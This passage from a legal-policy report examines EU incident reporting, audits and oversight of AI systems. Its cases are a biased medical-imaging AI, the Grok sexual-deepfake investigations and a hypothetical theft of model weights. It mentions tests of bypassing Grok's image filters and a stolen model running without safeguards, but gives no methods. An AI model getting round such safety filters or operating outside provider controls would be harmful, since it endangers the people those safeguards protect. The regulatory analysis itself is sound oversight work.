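Notified bodies audit the manufacturers of such devices at least once every 12 months. They must also carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and may visit suppliers. Corvane can therefore expect its next routine audit by August 2029, whether or not Nodula has missed a tumour.

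An incident can bring the auditors back sooner. Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to have a procedure for responding when it learns of a vigilance case. Its options include:

- taking no action, if the case is clearly unrelated to the certificate;
- following the manufacturer's investigation;
- reviewing documents, testing the product or arriving unannounced, if the case probably puts the certificate at risk;
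- making its audits more frequent, or checking the affected product at the next one.

Nothing in the AI Act links incidents to audits as explicitly. The notified body still makes a judgement, but it cannot file the report away and do nothing. It already has the tests that Corvane submitted for its certificate. In June, it visits Galway without notice and asks for the results broken down by sex, which it did not request the year before.

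Under Article 94 of the device regulation, vigilance data, including incident reports, can also lead an authority to evaluate a device. This procedure can replace the one in Article 79 of the AI Act, because Article 74(4) of the Act applies a product law's own procedures where they offer equivalent protection.

The AI Act gives little detail on the notified body's part in an incident investigation. Article 73(6) requires the provider to cooperate with the body "where relevant". The Commission's draft guidance introduces a list of situations where this would apply, but the list is empty. The final version could fill it with the options that device law already gives notified bodies.

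Corvane then decides to retrain Nodula, and needs the notified body's approval before releasing the new version because the change could affect the device's safety. Unlike Ostrander, which could approve its own repair, Corvane has to persuade the people investigating the failure.

### When the same fault requires two reports

On 18 June, Corvane finishes analysing 5,200 scans from customers. Nodula misses 6% of tumours in men and 17% in women. The case may therefore also involve sex discrimination, which would breach EU law that protects fundamental rights.

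If it does, Corvane has to report under the AI Act by 3 July. If enough countries are affected for a widespread infringement, the deadline is 20 June. Corvane sends the report to the national authority Portugal has chosen for this purpose, which may not be the one that received the vigilance report. That authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days, even though the device authority has been working on the case since May.

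| Question | Vigilance report | AI Act report |
|---|---|---|
| What does it concern? | The patient's late diagnosis | The higher miss rate for women |
| When does Corvane become aware? | 16 May 2029 | 18 June 2029 |
| When must it report? | By 31 May | By 3 July, or by 20 June for a widespread infringement |
| Who receives it? | The Portuguese device authority | The authority that Portugal has chosen |

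Requiring both reports is reasonable because they contain different facts, but their causes overlap. If the two authorities do not share their files, one could decide that a new warning label is enough to protect patients while the other concludes that Corvane must retrain the software.

Article 73(9) similarly reduces reporting for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission applies it to AI in critical infrastructure, where the NIS 2 directive and the directive on critical entities require reports, and to some financial AI under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Under the AI Act, these providers would then report only breaches of fundamental rights. One of the Commission's examples of such a breach is a system that cuts electricity to low-income areas first because it uses a proxy for household income.

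This interpretation has two weaknesses. NIS 2 places the reporting duty on the company that runs the service, such as a grid operator, but Article 73(9) refers to *providers* with equivalent duties. A software company that sells AI to the operator may have no such duty, in which case it would still have to report a death or an irreversible blackout under the AI Act. The draft also contradicts itself, because an earlier passage treats some disruptions reported under NIS 2 as serious incidents under the Act.

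The Act does not reduce incident reporting for products such as toys and lifts, and the Commission acknowledges that their makers may have to report the same incident twice. The Omnibus lets the Commission remove overlaps between the Act and product law by 2 August 2027, but only for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it cannot use this power to merge incident reports under Article 73.

Parliament and Council solved the problem for machinery in the Omnibus by moving it to the part of Annex I to which most of the AI Act, including Article 73, does not apply. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect, among others, the Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If a factory robot's AI injures a worker after that date, the manufacturer should have to report it only under machinery law. The 2025 draft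 guidance still lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, so the Commission will have to correct it.

### Whether the duty to report has already begun

The Omnibus postponed the definition of a high-risk system in Article 6 but not Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists as starting on 2 August 2026. Institutions and lawyers have described the result differently.

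Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats the reporting duty as postponed. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* give 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. When Parliament and Council announced their provisional agreement in May 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the rules due for postponement.

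Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that the Omnibus brought the monitoring and reporting duties forward to 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. The Act originally delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until 2 August 2027, and those obligations would have included reporting. The Omnibus replaced this phrase with a list of postponed sections that does not include Article 73, the reporting duty. On this view, the maker of an AI medical device would already have to report discrimination.

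The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, support the conclusion that nobody has to report yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the draft confirms that the Omnibus postponed Article 6 itself, so Article 73 covers no high-risk systems for now.

This is more convincing than Digital Policy Alert's reading, which would require a company to report incidents with a high-risk system before the Act's definition of such a system applies. The exemption for older systems in Article 111 also counts against that reading. Latvijas Banka's explanation is not quite right either, because the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself. The Commission could remove the remaining doubt with a sentence in its final guidance.

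Article 79 has also applied since August 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems. A national authority could already evaluate a hiring tool that threatens fundamental rights, but would have few requirements in the Act to check it against. Until December 2027, rejected applicants must rely mainly on equality and data protection law. Patients are better protected in the meantime, because device makers must already report injuries and undergo audits under the Medical Device Regulation.

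## Grok on X: an AI system inside a large platform

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is not a high-risk system in ordinary use, so the AI Act requires no conformity assessment before release and no incident reports under Article 73. But Grok also runs inside the social network X, which is a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires separate risk assessments and a yearly audit, and the AI Office has supervised AI systems inside such platforms since 2 August 2026.

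### From an edit button to several investigations

Just before Christmas 2025, X users got a button that let them alter any picture on the platform with Grok, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some used it to undress women and children in real photographs. By early January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). On 14 January, X said that xAI had restricted image editing and had blocked images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name the countries, Jones reported for Deutsche Welle.

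The Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission an "ad hoc" risk assessment before the launch. The Commission had asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, three months before the button appeared, according to IT-Online. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is associated with the case.

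Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), X's lead data protection regulator in the EU, followed on 17 February with an inquiry under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Among other things, it is checking whether X carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before a company uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

| Authority | Law | Assessment at issue | Position in early December 2026 |
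|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | Yearly risk assessments and one before launch | Investigation open, no fine |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Data protection impact assessment | No published decision found |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | X's assessment of the risk of illegal content | Evidence gathered, decision pending |
| AI Office | AI Act | Safeguards against sexual images | Ban in force since 2 December, no announced case against Grok |

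In October, Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had complied with British law. In the EU, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, the Commission has so far fined only X and the shopping platform Temu under the DSA, and the fine on X predates the Grok case.

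That earlier fine of €120 million, issued in December 2025, concerned X's blue checkmarks and other matters. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), but X is still challenging the fine in court.

### What X had to assess before the launch

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year and before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find. The pre-launch assessment is the closest thing in this case to a pre-release test. If X had carried one out and sent it to the Commission, the Commission would have had a warning before the first image appeared.

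X probably made no such assessment. A senior Commission official said in January that there were grounds to believe X had not made one when it launched Grok's functions in Europe, according to Jones. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

X's best defence may be that Grok is a separate service from the platform. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between them and found that xAI offers Grok in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the assessment also has to cover. This is convincing for the edit button, which worked on pictures posted on X, but harder to apply to images that someone makes in the separate Grok app and never posts on X. If the Commission accepts a narrow definition, a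 platform could keep its riskiest AI out of its reports by running it through another company.

The yearly audit comes too late to replace an assessment before launch. The platform selects the auditor, who gives a positive, qualified or negative opinion. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. An auditor could criticise X for leaving out Grok, but in the normal yearly cycle the criticism would come months after users had the button.

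### The ban since 2 December 2026

The DSA does not ban any particular AI tool, so the European Parliament and Council used the AI Omnibus to add two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

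A provider breaks the ban if its system exists to produce such images, as a "nudification" app does. The provider of a general tool like Grok breaks it if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

Test results matter a great deal in the second situation. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that has never tried to bypass its own filters will struggle to demonstrate this. The preamble treats tests involving child sexual abuse material as legitimate, but only where national law provides a defence for them. Evaluators in a country without such a defence may be unable to test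 this part of the ban directly.

A provider that ignores reports of misuse may no longer be able to claim that its safeguards are adequate. For services that the provider controls, such as Grok on X, the preamble suggests ways to track and report misuse but does not specify who should receive the reports. Victims' complaints can therefore help prove a breach even if the AI Office receives no incident report.

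The ban cannot apply to the images from last winter, since it did not exist then. xAI might also argue that Grok is exempt because it was placed on the market before 2 December 2026. This argument looks weak because Article 111 exempts some older high-risk systems from the Act's other rules, but expressly "without prejudice" to the bans in Article 5.

Private misuse of Grok is mostly a matter for the criminal courts, because the Act's ban on use applies to deployers. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

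On the first day of the ban, the Commission acted under the DSA, not the AI Act. It sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times. Using the DSA was sensible because those companies distribute or advertise apps that others make. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

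### Which authority supervises Grok

The AI Office has authority over Grok for two reasons. xAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, and one version of the chatbot runs inside X, a very large platform. The first reason also applies to the separate Grok app, so the Office's authority under the AI Act is broader than the scope of X's audit under the DSA.

Article 75 also leaves certain systems of police, border and financial institutions to national authorities. These and its other exceptions apply only to the first ground, and the article does not repeat them for AI inside very large platforms. A literal reading therefore puts the AI Office in charge of supervising a credit-scoring tool built into a large shopping platform, even if a bank provides the tool.

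The AI Office has sole authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If an advertising agency used Grok to make intimate images of a celebrity without consent, a national authority would have to pursue the agency, while the AI Office dealt with xAI.

National authorities also supervise the many small nudification apps built on another company's model. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, shortly before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. A victim in Antwerp can complain to the AI Office about Grok, but may find no Belgian authority able to act against a small app that does the same thing.

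### Incident reports and tests before sale

Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to the Office instead of national authorities. The ordinary deadlines and the seven-day duty to act still apply.

If LinkedIn, a very large platform, built a hiring tool like the fictional Tamis into its service and the tool rejected women in Austria, Belgium and Germany, LinkedIn would report to the AI Office. The Office would have to pass the information promptly to the authority in the provider's home state, probably Ireland. Article 75(1a) does not require the Office to tell the Austrian, Belgian or German authorities, although the rejected applicants live there. With the independent tool, each of those three authorities would have received a report.

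None of this applies to Grok's images, since an image generator is not normally high-risk. xAI might have a separate duty to report under Article 55, as the provider of a model with systemic risk. But a chatbot can pass image requests to a different, smaller model, so this duty depends on which model produced the images.

Article 75(1e) also makes the Office responsible for conformity assessments before sale of high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside check. The Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and at the provider's expense. If a body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

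The provision will probably cover few systems. Most regulated products stay with national authorities, which leaves mainly biometric tools, such as a platform's tool for reading emotions from users' faces. For such a tool, the Office would have to investigate any incident and would also be responsible for the tests before sale. This should make it easy to compare the incident with the test results, although the Office might be reluctant to find fault with an assessment done in its name.

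### How the AI Office can investigate a system

Under Article 75a, the Office can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model, but not before opening an investigation. The Office can also use its powers before it opens an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

It is less clear whether the Office ever has to investigate. Article 75a uses the word "may", but the preamble gives the Office "the same role and responsibility" as a national market surveillance authority. A national authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. A victims' group could rely on that comparison if the Office did nothing about a new wave of images.

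The Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A formal decision obliges the company to answer fully or risk a fine. The Office can also order the company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant documents.

When a national judge must authorise entry for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary or demand the Office's file. The Office can also appoint independent auditors, who differ from X's yearly auditor in several ways.

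| | Yearly audit under the DSA | Auditors under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The platform | The AI Office |
| When they work | At least once a year | When the Office wants help with monitoring or enforcement |
| What they check | Compliance with the DSA | Compliance with the AI Act |
| What follows | The platform responds to recommendations | The Office may open a case and order changes |
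| What becomes public | The report, with confidential parts removed | The main content of the Office's final decisions |

If xAI offered binding commitments, such as stricter filters and regular outside tests, the Office could accept them under Article 75b and close the case. It could reopen the case if the facts changed materially, or if xAI had broken its commitments or supplied misleading information. If the Office accepts no commitments, it sends preliminary findings and can then find a breach, order corrections and impose fines. To enforce an order, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

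National authorities cannot enforce the AI Act against Grok's provider themselves, so they depend on their right to send the Office a request. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient" reasons to suspect a breach. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer without undue delay, and within four months at most. If it investigates, it must report major developments to the country that made the request.

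The Office's four-month limit for deciding whether to act is long for this kind of harm. X announced its restrictions about three weeks after the edit button appeared, but an authority that had asked on the first day could still have been waiting for an answer in April. Article 75a also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

### Where the two laws meet

The "first point of entry" in Recital 32 of the Omnibus is meant to spare a platform from assessing the same system twice and to let the AI Office start with the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The Commission's DSA staff may also ask the Office for its opinion, for instance on whether a system falls under one of the AI Act's bans.

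The Office would have found little about Grok at first, because X's reports left the chatbot out. An empty risk assessment does not protect a company, since the Office can still investigate afterwards. But how much the Office learns from the assessment, its first point of entry, depends on what the platform chooses to include.

Under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". The company under suspicion can therefore refuse to let the AI Office use the documents that the Office is supposed to start with under the recital. The Office could still read the published versions, but platforms may remove confidential information from them, and a detailed test of a filter is likely to be confidential.

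Article 75a(8) is stricter about sharing in the other direction, from the AI Office to the DSA staff. Information that the AI Office collects with its powers over systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation" (the AI Act), and the article makes no exception for a company that consents to other uses. A willing company can still send the same document directly to the DSA staff.

Both teams work in the Commission's department for digital policy. Suppose that on 11 January 2027 X gives the DSA team the results of an internal test from December 2026, in which 30 of 200 attempts to get round Grok's filters succeeded. The results could help show that Grok breaks the new ban. If X refuses to let the AI Office use them, the Office has to request them again under the AI Act, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the Office sends a formal decision on 25 January with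 a three-week deadline, it receives the results on 15 February, five weeks after the DSA team did.

Older competition cases suggest that the Office could act on what its colleagues know, though it may not be allowed to. In 1989, in a case about the chemical company Dow Benelux, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry to check what it had learned. In 1992, in a case about Spanish banks, the court held that national authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about the Commission's information. They could not use it as evidence, but could rely on it to justify opening their own case.

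The same approach would make sense here, and the limits would then delay the Office but not block it. X could reply that the recital restricts any use for "supervision and enforcement", which is broader than use as evidence. No court has decided this question under the AI Act.

The Irish Data Protection Commission may be able to get the AI Office's file more easily than the DSA team can. Like the Austrian equality body in the Tamis case, it can request documents under Article 77 from the market surveillance authority, which for Grok is the AI Office. It would still have to explain how such a request fits with Article 75a(8), but Article 77 exists to help such bodies enforce other laws. The Omnibus contains no similar provision for the DSA team.

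### The case for the limits

A company that answers a regulator's question has a right to know what it is accused of. X might describe its filters one way if asked whether it managed its platform's risks reasonably, and might consult different lawyers if its answer could prove a prohibited practice. The fines are also separate, at up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and up to 7% under the AI Act's ban on prohibited practices. The AI Act's preamble tells authorities to respect the principle against punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

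The limits also stop the Commission from choosing the law that gives it the easiest access to a company and then using the results everywhere. If the Commission obtained evidence under the wrong law, X would have another argument in court. X is already challenging the €120 million fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support that challenge, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026).

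The argument that platforms will write franker risk assessments if a second regulator cannot use them is less persuasive, because a frank report can already hurt a platform under the DSA. In its preliminary findings on scam advertisements, the Commission noted that Meta had acknowledged the risk in four annual reports while barely changing its approach, according to Infokava. X's reports were hardly frank about Grok, even though they never had to serve as evidence under the AI Act.

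Answers to an investigator's questions and papers from an inspection deserve protection, because the company gave them up under pressure and for a stated purpose. The limits are harder to defend for risk assessments and audit reports, because every very large platform must produce them whether or not it is under suspicion, and the Omnibus makes them the AI Office's starting point. If the company can withhold consent for those documents, the main effect is that the Commission has to request them twice.

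## A theft of model weights: one event, several reports

After a cyberattack, the company has to send the same facts to several authorities because cybersecurity, data protection and financial law each have their own reporting duty.

### One theft and its deadlines

Suppose that Halvorsen, whose main EU office is in Denmark, also sells Tern Desk, a customer-service assistant. Customers install it as a desktop program, and the model runs on Halvorsen's servers. Lohmark, a fictional bank in Frankfurt, uses Tern Desk to answer questions about accounts and payments.

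In June 2028, intruders log in to Halvorsen's network with an engineer's stolen password. They copy Tern's weights, the contact details of 6,000 subscribers to Halvorsen's own chatbot, and the chats of 2,400 Lohmark customers, some with account numbers. Halvorsen discovers the theft at 9:00 on Tuesday 13 June and tells Lohmark at 10:00 the next day. The bank classifies the theft as a major incident at 15:00 that day.

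The table is based on the law in force in December 2026. It assumes that every duty applies, that each company reports as late as permitted, and that Halvorsen resolves the incident on 11 August.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Halvorsen to the AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 18 June (5 days) | 16 July (every four weeks); final report 10 October (60 days after resolution) |
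| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Halvorsen to the Danish cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Severe incident affecting a product's security | 14 June, 9:00 (24 hours) | 16 June, 9:00 (72 hours); final report 16 July (a month after the second) |
| NIS 2, Article 23 | Halvorsen to the Danish cyber response team | Significant incident at a company the directive covers | 14 June, 9:00 (24 hours) | 16 June, 9:00 (72 hours); final report 16 July (a month after the second) |
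| GDPR, Article 33 | Halvorsen to the Danish data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 16 June, 9:00 (72 hours) | Missing details in stages; no final deadline |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Lohmark to the data protection authority in Hesse | As above | 17 June, 10:00 (72 hours) | As above |
| DORA, Article 19 | Lohmark to BaFin, the German financial regulator | Major incident affecting the bank's computer systems or data | 14 June, 19:00 (4 hours after classification, and within 24 hours of awareness) | 17 June, 19:00 (72 hours after the first); final report 17 July (a month after the second) |

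The two companies send at least 14 reports, nine of them by 18 June. The bank's deadlines start only when it hears about the theft. Data protection law requires Halvorsen, which handles the chats on Lohmark's behalf, to tell the bank "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The companies may also have to warn customers and other affected people.

### When each duty applies

Halvorsen must file the report the Code requires because it signed the Code's safety chapter. A company that has not signed could argue that a theft of weights is not, by itself, a serious incident under the AI Act.

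The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. The Act covers Tern Desk because customers install the program, and also covers the servers the program depends on. If Halvorsen offered Tern only through a website, the Act would probably not apply.

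An incident is severe under the Cyber Resilience Act if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. The theft of the chats meets the first test. The theft of the weights alone might not, although Halvorsen's lawyers would have to consider whether a thief could study the weights to find inputs that make Tern Desk reveal customers' data. If the intruders had entered through a flaw in Tern Desk, Halvorsen would also have to report the flaw and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

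AI development is not among the sectors NIS 2 covers, but Halvorsen is covered if its hosted service counts as cloud computing. The directive defines cloud computing as on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Its preamble includes software that customers use as an online service, so Halvorsen's service probably qualifies. Halvorsen could argue that it sells a model's answers, not computing resources.

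For cloud providers, a 2024 Commission regulation treats the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. Weights that a company keeps confidential would very likely count as trade secrets, so NIS 2 is the cybersecurity law most likely to cover the theft of the weights themselves, if the company falls within its scope. NIS 2 also lists banks, but Lohmark reports under DORA instead.

The GDPR requires two reports because Halvorsen decides how to use its subscribers' data and Lohmark decides how to use its customers' chats. The weights could also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from Tern, stealing the weights would itself be a data breach.

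Lohmark has to report under DORA only if the incident is major. That is likely if the assistant supports a critical function such as payments, because intruders gained access and took customer data. If the assistant only gave out branch opening hours, the bank would probably have nothing to report. The loss of Halvorsen's weights does not affect whether the bank's incident is major, but the bank may voluntarily warn BaFin of a significant cyber threat.

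If the intruders had taken just the weights, and nobody could extract personal data from them, only the duties under the Code and NIS 2 would clearly apply. The number of reports would fall from 14 to six, even though the weights are the most dangerous thing the intruders took.

### The same facts in different forms

Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes the EU's incident rules as having similar but not identical content, deadlines and templates. The table compares the information requested under the five sets of rules over the whole series of reports.

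| Information | Code | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS 2 | GDPR | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the company has done about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | Root cause | Root cause or type of threat | Root cause or type of threat | Not required | Root cause |
| Whether the act was malicious | No separate item | Yes | Yes | No separate item | Yes, through the type of incident |
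| Who was affected | Victims or affected group | No separate item | No separate item | Types and approximate numbers of people and records | Number of clients |
| Technical traces of the intruders | No separate item | No separate item | Yes, if available | No | Yes, if available |
| Financial losses | No separate item | No | No separate item | No | Yes |
| Which AI model was involved | Yes | No | No | No | No |
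| What the stolen model can do | No | No | No | No | No |

Halvorsen therefore describes the break-in and its response in four series of reports, and Lohmark in two more. Denmark's cyber response team receives nearly the same account twice, once under the Cyber Resilience Act and once under NIS 2.

The differences are partly justified. A data protection authority needs to know how many people to protect, and a financial regulator needs to know whether losses could spread. But the differing deadlines force engineers to answer similar questions repeatedly while they are still finding out what the intruders took. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) recommends a single internal process for incidents under the AI Act, NIS 2 and related laws, using the same monitoring, logs and forensic tools. That would make the reports more consistent,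 but the company would still have to file each one.

### What the AI Office and the cyber teams do not learn

None of the four other laws requires the recipient of a report to tell the AI Office. The Danish cyber response team shares reports with its counterparts in other affected countries and, under the Cyber Resilience Act, also with market surveillance authorities. BaFin passes DORA reports to the European financial authorities and to cybersecurity authorities. An official could still contact the AI Office, within the limits of confidentiality.

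Halvorsen tells the Office about the theft directly because it signed the Code. If a company that had not signed suffered the same theft and decided it was not a serious incident, the Danish team could know within 24 hours, while the Office might only read about it in the press weeks later.

The link is also missing in the other direction, because Commitment 9 does not require the Office to pass Halvorsen's report to the people who would warn hospitals and power companies about the stolen model. Article 55 requires providers to inform national authorities "as appropriate", but these are the authorities responsible for the AI Act, not cyber response teams.

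Those people would need to know what Tern can do. The relevant figure is the 38% success rate that outside evaluators measured without safeguards, because Halvorsen's filters and identity checks run on its own servers and would not restrict a thief running the weights elsewhere. The AI Office has that figure in the Model Report, but the Danish team may know only that a cloud company has lost a trade secret.

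No form requires this figure or the amount of hardware a thief would need to run the model. NIS 2 requires Halvorsen to assess the incident's severity and impact, so it could include the test results there, and the Danish team could ask for them as part of a status update. But a security team that normally deals with stolen passwords and disrupted services may not think to ask, and Halvorsen may be reluctant to volunteer evidence that its stolen model is good at attacking networks.

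The AI Office can at least look up the results, which the Danish team cannot do. The theft would probably undermine Halvorsen's argument that Tern is safe and so require a new assessment, but better filters on Halvorsen's servers would not make the stolen copy safer.

### The single reporting portal

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would create a single portal for incident reports. It covers data and cyber law and is separate from the AI Omnibus adopted in 2026. The portal's slogan was "report once, share many", according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. ENISA would run the portal, which would forward each report to the right authorities.

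Commission slides circulated by the Council of the EU list five laws whose reports would have to go through the portal: NIS 2, the GDPR, DORA, the directive on critical entities and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services. The last two would add no reports in the Halvorsen case. According to the slides, the portal could cut reporting by up to 80%. The Commission also wanted to let ENISA build the portal on the platform that receives reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that reports under the AI Act were "not yet included".

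The proposed portal would mainly change where companies send reports. The triggers, content and deadlines in NIS 2 would stay the same, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Financial firms have also doubted that the portal would simplify their obligations, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* (Risk.net).

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed an EU portal in a paper circulated as the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies trust their national cyber teams, which help victims as well as collecting reports, and that a central store of information about weaknesses across 27 countries would be a dangerous target. They wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and ENISA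 to run only a website telling companies where to report.

CENTR adds that supervision under NIS 2, DORA and the GDPR usually depends on where a company is established, so most companies are already supervised by one country. This is true of both Halvorsen and Lohmark. They file several reports because several laws apply within each country.

The Council of the EU largely accepted the objections. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), replaced the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state, where one notification would reach all the relevant authorities. ENISA's website would not accept reports. The draft also kept a rule allowing a Cyber Resilience Act report to count as the NIS 2 report if it contained the necessary information.

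The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) collects national comments from June. Germany objected even to a national entry point modelled on the EU one, and Czechia noted that a group of national cyber authorities had adopted common templates for NIS 2 reports at the end of May. The Council postponed a vote planned for 29 June because of disagreements, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026).

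Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that they kept the national entry points and that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft, produced by two parliamentary committees in June, that includes cybersecurity measures.

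The Council would also change the rules for reporting data breaches. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that companies would have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Halvorsen might then not have to report the theft of its subscribers' contact details.

With these changes, the six series of reports in the Halvorsen case would become four, or three if the subscribers' data did not meet the higher threshold. That reduction is well short of 80%, and Halvorsen would still report separately to the AI Office and through the Cyber Resilience Act platform. The changes might also come too late for a theft in June 2028, because the May draft gave member states 30 months to start using the entry points. If the law entered into force in July 2027, they would have until January 2030.

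### Whether AI Act reports should go through the portal

The May draft does not include AI Act reports among those that would go through the national entry points. The title of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* mandate for negotiations lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended, but the amendment could concern something other than incident reports. Lewis Silkin says the entry points in the October position are for cyber and data incidents.

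DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for the AI Act to be included. The industry group wants one EU portal, built on the Cyber Resilience Act platform, and one template that follows international standards. It also wants lawmakers to fix the differing deadlines, which it says force companies to file premature updates.

The proposal would help Halvorsen because one account of the theft could reach the AI Office and the Danish team together, without either relying on the other to pass it on. It would help even more where a company has not signed the Code, because the Office could learn of a theft that the company had reported only under NIS 2.

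The case for a single form is weaker for incidents that have little to do with cybersecurity. If a hiring tool rejects women unfairly, the market surveillance authority needs to know about the applicants and the training data, and a cyber response team can do little with the report. A form that covered both kinds of incident could be longer than the ones it replaced.

National entry points are also a poor fit for reports about models, because a provider already sends these reports to one EU body and routing them through Copenhagen would add a step. The governments' security objection applies too, since a report on stolen weights may describe weaknesses that other intruders could use. That objection is less persuasive against forwarding a short notice to the AI Office, which already receives full reports from the Code's signatories.

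A reasonable compromise would be to include only cyber breaches involving models with systemic risk, and to send the AI Office a copy of any such report, whichever law required it. The form would also need a question about what the stolen model can do without safeguards. If the portal only forwarded today's forms, the Danish team would learn of the theft sooner, or with less paperwork, but would not learn that the thieves now had a model able to attack a company's network.

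## Proposals for joining tests, incident reports and audits

No EU rule requires the AI Office to compare an incident with the provider's earlier tests of the model. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make that comparison easier or require someone to act on the result.

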